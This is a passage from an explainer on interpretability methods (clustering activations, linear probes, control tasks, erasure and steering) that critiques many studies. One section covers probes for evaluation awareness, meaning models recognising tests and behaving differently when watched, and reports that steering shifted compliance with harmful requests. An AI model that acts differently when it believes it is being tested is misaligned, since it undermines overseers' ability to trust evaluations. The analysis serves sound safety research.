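Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, so many researchers leave that token out. Delisle and Tan found that this works for some models but not others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share was still 99.7%. The Qwen clusters described earlier came from the instruction-tuned version of that model, and the experimenter had dropped the first token. Dropping it probably didn't solve the problem, though scaling the activations to length 1 may have limited it.

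The number of tokens taken from each document also matters. The same experimenter fitted the clusters to a million activations from 50,000 documents, an average of 20 per document. Tokens from one document share a topic, a format and much of their preceding text. If most of a "medical" cluster came from a few long papers, the cluster might reflect those papers rather than medicine in general. Counting the documents that contribute to each cluster would help to detect this.

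Changing the mix of texts can reverse the result even if the model and algorithm stay the same. In the two-by-two example, let p be the share of textbooks, with the topics still evenly balanced. Splitting by format leaves a squared error of 0.25 per point for any p, while splitting by topic leaves 9p(1 − p). The error from splitting by topic is 2.25 when there are equal numbers of quizzes and textbooks, but it falls below 0.25 when textbooks make up less than about 3% of the sample. At that point, k-means with k = 2 splits the texts by topic instead of format.

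Wikipedia articles produce many clusters based on meaning, while collections full of code and licences produce many based on form. Both results could come from a model with the same geometry, so a claim about whether meaning or form dominates should name the corpus.

### A direction that changed its meaning

An older study of BERT shows that looking at a single corpus can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer activation at the special marker that opens the input. They then chose single neurons, each being one of the 768 numbers in that activation, and read the ten sentences in each dataset with the highest values for each neuron.

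For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a dataset of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking out or handing over objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a clear and apparently well-supported interpretation of the neuron.

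The first two patterns could also reflect either topic or form. The Quora sentences share a subject, but they also share a template close to "What is the meaning behind the song". The Wikipedia sentences are about history, and they also open with a date. Reading more top sentences from the same dataset wouldn't have shown which explanation was right.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. They also tested random directions in activation space. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences.

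"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that the ten sentences that most strongly activate a direction can share one pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. The paper attributes this partly to how the sentences cluster. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top ten sentences come from a different region in each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to resemble each other, so the top ten are likely to have something in common wherever they are. A pattern among them can therefore reflect a local cluster even if the direction has no general meaning.

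Some directions did have a more general meaning. The team measured whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily with each neuron's activation. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than would be expected to do so by chance.

A researcher could run the same test on clusters by fitting centroids on one corpus, assigning activations from another corpus to them, and checking whether the labels still apply. If academic abstracts are also assigned to a cluster named "patents", the cluster may follow formal technical prose rather than the topic of patents.

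### Untrained networks

Some clusters would appear even without training, and comparing a trained network with an untrained one can identify them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and randomized models.

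To score each feature, a language model described it from its strongest examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples really activated the feature. The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model tested, but in the smallest, the randomised network scored lower.

A random network can produce interpretable features because it still treats repeated input consistently. Each occurrence of "cat" starts with the same vector and goes through the same calculations. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector instead, the scores fell to near chance.

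In trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. Clusters that group different words by shared meaning or grammatical role are therefore better evidence of learning than clusters of a single token.

A comparison with an untrained network would be particularly useful for Liu's graph. Identical passages get identical activations whatever the weights are, so an untrained network would also group copied licences into components. Its attention would still mix some information from the previous token into the current one, so it might even separate colons after "Q" from other colons. If the "Q:" component appeared in a randomised Gemma model, training wouldn't be needed to explain it. The Qwen experimenter leaves a comparison with untrained models to future work.

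### K-means and sparse autoencoders

K-means also provides a baseline for SAEs, because it works like an SAE that represents each activation with only one feature, the centroid of its cluster.

In an informal comparison on Pythia-70M, k-means with as many clusters as the SAEs had features explained 72–87% of the variance, while the SAEs often explained over 90%. A similar test on GPT-2 gave about 87% for k-means and 95% for an SAE with 32 active features. These are rough figures, and one attempt to reproduce the Pythia result initially gave only 60%. Still, they suggest that a high percentage for an SAE doesn't prove that activations are sums of many separate features, since simply grouping the activations also explains most of the variance.

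A high share of variance explained can also hide large errors. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. For w = 0.97, which Delisle and Tan measured in the middle of GPT-2, the factor is about 33. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that one direction unexplained. A fair comparison between k-means and SAEs would report the error outside the dominant direction separately.

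Like ICA, an SAE can represent format and topic at once. With ten formats and ten topics, 20 features would cover every combination, while k-means would need 100 clusters.

However, an SAE's results also depend on the researcher's settings. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a small SAE to cluster sentences by type of reasoning. The size of the dictionary limits how many types the SAE can find, much as k does in k-means, and another setting limits how many types can apply to one sentence.

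### Repeating the analysis

Interpreting any one cluster is risky if the clustering changes with a different random start. The adjusted Rand index can measure how much it changes by comparing two runs with each other instead of with labels. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* lists stability across random starts among the checks still to do.

Rumbelow's formula for ranking regions by reliability needs only a single run. It gives each region the score

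D = log₁₀(nc²),

where n is the number of activations in the region and c is the length of the average of their unit vectors. If all the activations point the same way, c is 1, and it falls as they spread out. A region with 1,000 members scores 2.9 if c is 0.9, but only 2.4 if c is 0.5. The rank correlation between this score and a region's stability across runs was about 0.68, so large, tight regions were usually the most reproducible.

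Gordon and colleagues report that their clusters in Pythia-14M stayed much the same under reasonable changes in settings, such as the number of neighbours for each token, although other settings could move the boundaries.

The SAE features that most affect a model's predictions can be the least stable across training runs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and ranked the features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. On average, about 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of the top features were different ways of rebuilding the same dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training, most of the top 50 features recurred across runs.

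Even perfect stability wouldn't show that a cluster is meaningful. Copies of a licence would cluster together in every run.

### Naming the clusters

The last choice is which examples to read. Researchers often label a cluster from the members closest to its centroid, which can be a tiny fraction of the cluster. The test of the large Qwen clusters against decoys used the closest 0.01%.

A cluster of texts that share a format can look like a topic cluster when judged by its most central examples. Suppose 80% of the quizzes in the two-by-two example were about chemistry and 20% about history. The centroid of the quiz cluster would move to (1.5, 0.3), which is 0.2 from the chemistry quizzes and 0.8 from the history ones. The 20 most central examples would all be about chemistry. A person or model that read only those would probably call the cluster "chemistry questions", even though it also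 contained every history quiz.

The labeller's instructions can also affect the names. Specht and colleagues had a model name their groups, and instructed it to treat next-token predictions as a secondary signal in early layers but to "weight them heavily" in late layers. The names could therefore shift from current words to likely continuations in later layers, even if the groups themselves didn't. This can't have affected the counts of semantic and syntactic groups, because the classifiers that sorted the groups into types weren't given these names.

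Rumbelow also warns that a label usually describes only the strongest similarity among a region's members. If a region contains one word in one grammatical role, the labeller will probably report the word and miss the role. Comparing the region with its nearest neighbours could reveal the role, since a neighbouring region might contain the same word in a different one. Labellers should also see random members of each cluster, including some near its edge. In the quiz example, a random sample of 20 would contain about four history questions.

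## What probes and interventions can establish

When researchers cluster activations, they work out afterwards what each group has in common. With a probe, they start from a label, such as "chemistry" or "quiz", and check whether a simple classifier can recover it from the activations. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the property in a readable form. The activations may still cluster by something else, and the model may never use the property. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

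### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer's activations contain a text's topic. They run the model on texts about chemistry and history and save one activation per text. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

P(chemistry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one entry for each entry in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on.

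A linear probe needs a separate test on new texts because it can fit almost any labels if there are few enough examples. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so a probe can nearly always separate 2,000 activations perfectly, even if a coin toss decided the labels. A probe trained on those random labels would do no better than chance on new texts.

A probe's perfect score on new texts is little evidence of how the activations cluster. In the two-by-two example used for k-means, suppose that changing the topic moved an activation by only 0.1, while changing the format still moved it by 3. Topic would then account for about 0.1% of the variance, and k-means with two clusters would split the texts by format. But as long as random variation was much smaller than 0.1, a probe with w = (0, 1) would get every topic right, because it uses only the topic direction.

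### Control tasks

Even on new sentences, a probe for parts of speech could do well by learning which tag usually goes with each word, because most of the words also occur in the training sentences. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and learning its tag.

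Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

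Adding 1,000 hidden units to the probe raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging but by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain the small advantage in accuracy.

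Belinkov (2022) reviewed this and other limitations of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Belinkov also describes another approach, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalizes a complicated probe even if it is accurate.

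*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a control task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and an activation usually contains information about its word, so high accuracy on random tags may partly reflect information in the activations, not just the probe's capacity to memorise.

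A probe can also have high selectivity without using the property it is meant to detect. Suppose every chemistry text is a quiz and every history text is a textbook page. A probe could identify the topic perfectly from the layout but would do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into models' internal workings, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but in this case the probe would have used only the layout.

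A better control keeps the suspected confound and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

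The same method would work for topic and format. Suppose 90% of the quizzes are about chemistry and 90% of the textbook pages are about history. A probe that uses only the format can predict the topic with 90% accuracy. If a researcher shuffles the topic labels among the quizzes, and separately among the textbook pages, a probe can still reach 90% from the format alone. The probe that uses only format has a selectivity of 0, while one that gets every topic right has a selectivity of 10 points.

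### When the source determines the label

Shuffling can't help if each label has only one format, because it would leave every label unchanged. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* studied a case like this. Its 750 questions came from three existing tests, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source of each question was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels divided the questions in the same way.

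The researchers then predicted each activation from the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, about 33.5%. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Subtracting everything that the source predicts also removes any average difference between kinds of reasoning, so the probe would have failed even if the model represented the three kinds perfectly. The number of options can't fully explain the original result, since the probe remained almost perfect when the researchers used only the two tests with four options. So neither the original 100% accuracy nor the later 33.5% is evidence about whether the model represents kinds of reasoning. To find out, researchers would need questions that require different kinds of reasoning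 but have the same layout and source.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers want to detect it because results could be misleading if the model behaves differently during tests. The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated topic from structure by rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions. The language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the messages, set aside those that wouldn't fit a benchmark template, and turned the rest into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Its instructions for multiple choice were to give four options, preserve the original task, and avoid marking the correct option or mentioning an evaluation.

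The probes could also have used length to tell benchmark questions from chat messages, because the questions had a median of 248 characters and the messages 113. Devbunova therefore sampled chat messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, which left 1,076 of each. The probes used the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

A standard probe learned only from the original benchmark questions and chat messages. A "paired" probe learned from both contexts in both formats. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation at layer 24:

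| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue dataset, labelled as evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe almost always misclassified rewritten chat messages as evaluations. A formal, academic tone alone had almost no effect, so the probe probably relied on the layout. Some early rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake. Removing these answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to 94–95%, so they hadn't caused the errors.

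The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four datasets. With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two datasets from two others, so this one might have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the context, for example by detecting DeepSeek-V3's style in the rewritten messages. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little sign of a test, so the 100% score looks more like recognition of a dataset than of a test. Prompts from new datasets, rewritten by another model, would be a stricter test.

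In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same crossed prompts to test what models could report, rather than what probes could detect. They scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The highest AUROC across 32 model runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed prompts.

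However, probes did well in another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, which used 400 prompts from an existing dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment. Rewriting the prompts reduced Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones. They conclude that the model's internal representation persists when the format changes.

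The dataset makes this conclusion less certain. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that a classifier using only the words in the same 400 prompts reached an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests from users, so words such as "choices" and "write" reveal the label. If the rewrites preserved enough of these differences, the probes could have relied on them.

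Noël also compared published results with a control for directions built from paired prompts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two prompts in pair i, the original direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The control is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is randomly 1 or −1. Random signs remove the consistent difference between the two kinds of prompt. Even so, the controls for four Qwen2.5 models scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. This is possible partly because the score uses whichever layer separates the prompts best, in either direction, so a meaningless direction has many chances to do well.

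The directions researchers find also depend on how they word the prompts. Noël paired each of six ways of presenting a prompt as an evaluation with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different wordings averaged 0.37. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, awareness appeared to increase with model size in 21 of the 36 combinations and to decrease in the other 15. Noël's claim is about the method, not about whether models can recognise a test.

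### Testing on another format

The best way to check whether a topic probe depends on format is to train it on one format, test it on both that format and another, and report both scores. A researcher could train the probe on quizzes, then test it on new quizzes and on textbook pages. Scores of 98% and 95% would suggest that the model represents the topic in much the same direction in both formats. If the scores were 98% and 52%, the probe would depend on something specific to quizzes.

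Low accuracy on the second format can mislead, though, because the probe's direction may still work when its cutoff doesn't. In the two-by-two example, chemistry quizzes are at (1.5, 0.5) and history quizzes at (1.5, −0.5). A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −1.5 scores them 0.5 and −0.5, so it classifies both correctly. It scores chemistry and history textbooks −2.5 and −3.5, so it labels them all as history and gets 50% right. But the chemistry textbooks still score higher, so the AUROC among textbooks is 1. Reporting AUROC as well as accuracy would show that the direction still separates the topics.

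A topic probe trained on quizzes may score well on textbooks only because words such as "acid" occur in both, so a high score doesn't prove that the model represents the topic in general. Researchers should also train a classifier on the words alone and test it on the same split. They should then train the probe on textbooks and test it on quizzes, because it may transfer less well that way. The equivalent test for a format probe is to train on one topic and test on another. North and colleagues used this kind of design when they tested probes for variable types on other programming languages.

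### Erasing a property

Even a probe that works across formats doesn't show that the model uses the property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a property was useless for the model's task because it had the same value in every training example. A probe could still learn to predict the property, so a model can represent information it has no reason to use.

Amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues (2021), tests for use by removing the property. Researchers train a linear probe and subtract the part of each activation that lies along its direction:

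h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²)w.

Researchers remove a probe's direction from the activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat this until probes fail. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how its predictions change.

Erasing the probe direction w = (0, 1) moves a chemistry quiz at (1.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0). History quizzes move to the same point, so the topic is gone and the format is intact. The probe with w = (1, 1) also separates the quizzes perfectly, but erasing its direction reduces the distance between topics from 1 to 0.71 and the distance between formats from 3 to 2.12. If the model's predictions then got worse, the researcher couldn't tell whether the cause was the loss of topic or format information. It helps to train the erasing probes on crossed texts and check that the other property is still readable afterwards.

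Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech and other grammatical properties from a model's activations. According to Belinkov, they found that removing a property could do little harm to the model's word predictions even when the property was easy to read from the activations. In an earlier study, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Some probes therefore find information that the model uses, but a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has done so.

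Removing a property from activations with a linear method can leave information about it in forms that a linear probe can't read, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. Removing many directions may also do damage whatever they represent, so researchers should remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

### Swapping activations

Researchers can also replace an activation with one from another text, or with an average of several activations, such as the "org" centroid that redirected Qwen's import line. If the output changes as expected for that replacement, the replacement contains information that later layers can use.

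In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for the activity associated with a word by averaging the activations at its occurrences and keeping only the neurons that stayed close to their average each time. They define a "chunk" as the region within a fixed distance of that average, measured only on those neurons. A chunk is therefore a kind of cluster whose members can differ freely on the other neurons.

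One test used a small recurrent network like Elman's, trained to predict the next letter in sequences containing the pattern ABCD. After reading A, the network normally predicted B. Researchers replaced its hidden state with the one for A, B or C and gave it B, C or D, respectively, as the next input. The prediction changed to C, D or E, as expected.

The result fits the paper's claim that these hidden states guide the network's predictions, but it doesn't isolate the state's effect, because the input letter changed as well. C always follows B in these sequences, so the network might have predicted C from the letter B alone. Changing the letter while leaving the old state in place would show how much the grafted state contributed.

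Wu and colleagues also report that inducing chunks in large language models changed how the models generated the associated concepts. In principle, the method could compare the effects of topic and format. A researcher could replace the activation at the colon in a chemistry quiz with one from a history quiz or a chemistry dialogue, then check whether the continuation's subject changed and whether its layout changed.

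### Steering and its controls

In steering, as in the animal lists, researchers add a vector to an activation, often the difference between the averages for two kinds of text. They need to compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length, because adding any large enough vector can change a model's output. In the study of reasoning modes, steering Qwen3-14B along the difference between two modes gave an accuracy of 40.0%, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so the higher accuracy is not strong evidence of an effect specific to that direction.

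Nayan and colleagues found a clearer effect when they steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at three layers along a direction that separated evaluation from deployment prompts. On 200 harmful requests, the model's compliance rate fell by 7.5 percentage points when they steered it towards deployment and rose by the same amount when they steered it towards evaluation. Random vectors had no such effect.

An intervention can show that a direction influences the model's behaviour, but not what the direction represents. A direction for benchmark layout might produce the same change in behaviour if the model had learned to treat benchmark questions differently from other questions.

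A small effect from weak steering also doesn't rule out a larger effect from stronger steering. When Nayan and colleagues steered other models at only one layer, the models' AUROC for recognising tests changed by at most 0.017.

### Stable regions

A model's output may not change smoothly as its activations move, which could be one reason why small pushes have little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They then ran prompt A with that activation replaced by

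A + α(B − A),

where α increased from 0 to 1 in 50 values. At each value, they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original position.

For prompts judged dissimilar, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For similar prompts, it changed steadily. The flat areas are called stable regions. In 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly.

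Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their examples don't support this very well. One "dissimilar" pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Both prompts are about the same house and differ only in their last word, which changes what can grammatically follow. The most likely next word is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". The other two pairs also share a subject and differ only in the last word.

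One "similar" pair ends in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which allow much the same continuations. These examples fit the constraint view at least as well as the concept view. However, there are only six pairs, and the researchers chose them by hand. Pairs from a crossed design would be a better test.

A stable region isn't necessarily a cluster, because its boundary depends on the model's output, not on where activations normally occur. A large region could contain several clusters or almost no natural activations. The result also may not hold for every model. Janiak and colleagues saw similar patterns in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, the model family used for Liu's graph and many of the other clustering results.

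### Specific effects and general damage

Interventions can mislead because damaging a model usually changes many predictions at once. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, set out criteria for separating a specific effect from general damage. They looked for SAE features that detect grammatical errors, using pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ by one word. The pairs covered 13 kinds of grammatical rule.

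For each rule, they chose the features that responded more strongly to incorrect sentences and set them to zero. If these features detect errors, the model should then find incorrect sentences more likely without changing its view of correct ones. The study required three results:

- **Effect on violations:** incorrect sentences become more likely, and by more than when the researchers remove the same number of random features.
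- **Stability:** the average log-likelihood of correct sentences changes by less than 0.05, and the change doesn't differ significantly from the one caused by removing random features.
- **Stronger effect on violations:** the removal affects incorrect sentences more than correct ones, again compared with random features.

The table shows how many of the 13 rules met each criterion with the required statistical support in at least one layer:

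| Model | Effect on violations | Stability | Stronger effect on violations | All three in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Only one rule in one model meets all three criteria. Measuring only the effect on violations would have led a researcher to report error detectors in all six models. For example, removing the features chosen for the quantifier rule in GPT-2 raised the log-likelihood of incorrect sentences by 0.44, but it also raised that of correct ones by 0.13. The features seem to affect sentences in general as well as errors.

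The criteria may be stricter than they sound. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, removing the chosen features changed correct sentences by 0.016, and removing random ones changed them by 0.029. The rule failed the stability test because these changes differed significantly, even though removing the chosen features did less damage.

The formula for the last criterion also compares the likelihoods of the two sentences after removal rather than how much each one changed, so the result depends partly on which sentence the model rated more likely to begin with. In the detailed GPT-2 results, the changes favoured incorrect sentences for 12 of the 13 rules, although some differences were tiny and Hardy and Padó had selected the layers that met the most criteria. The features may be somewhat more specific than the counts suggest.

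The negative result doesn't count against clusters based on constraints. The models preferred the correct sentence in 74–80% of pairs, so they had learned a good deal of grammar. They could apply this grammar by making permitted words more likely, without a separate feature for errors. Hardy and Padó also point out that the relevant features might be spread over several layers, or that the SAEs might have failed to capture them.

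Similar criteria would work for topic and format. Removing a set of "quiz layout" features should make the model worse at continuing quizzes and barely affect how well it continues novels and textbooks. It should also hurt quizzes more, and the other texts less, than removing random features does. The earlier interventions on country modules and on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku met some of these criteria.

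### Five claims and the evidence for each

Researchers often use the word "represents" for several different claims, and each one needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a property | Evidence needed | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It is readable | A probe works on new texts in a format and from a source absent from its training data, and does better than a classifier based on words and a probe with matched control labels | High accuracy on texts from the training datasets |
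| It forms clusters | Groups found without the labels match the property, recur in repeated runs and on other texts, and remain after the removal of duplicates | A successful probe |
| It dominates | In texts that cross topic with format, activations that share the property are closer than those that share the competing property, at a stated layer and by a stated measure | A few clear clusters, or texts in which only one property varies |
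| The model uses it | Erasing or swapping it changes the predictions that should depend on it, leaves others almost unchanged, and has a more specific effect than random changes of the same size | A successful probe, a clear cluster, or an intervention without controls |
| It is general across models | The same test gives the same result in several model families and sizes, with several prompt wordings | A result from one model or one wording |
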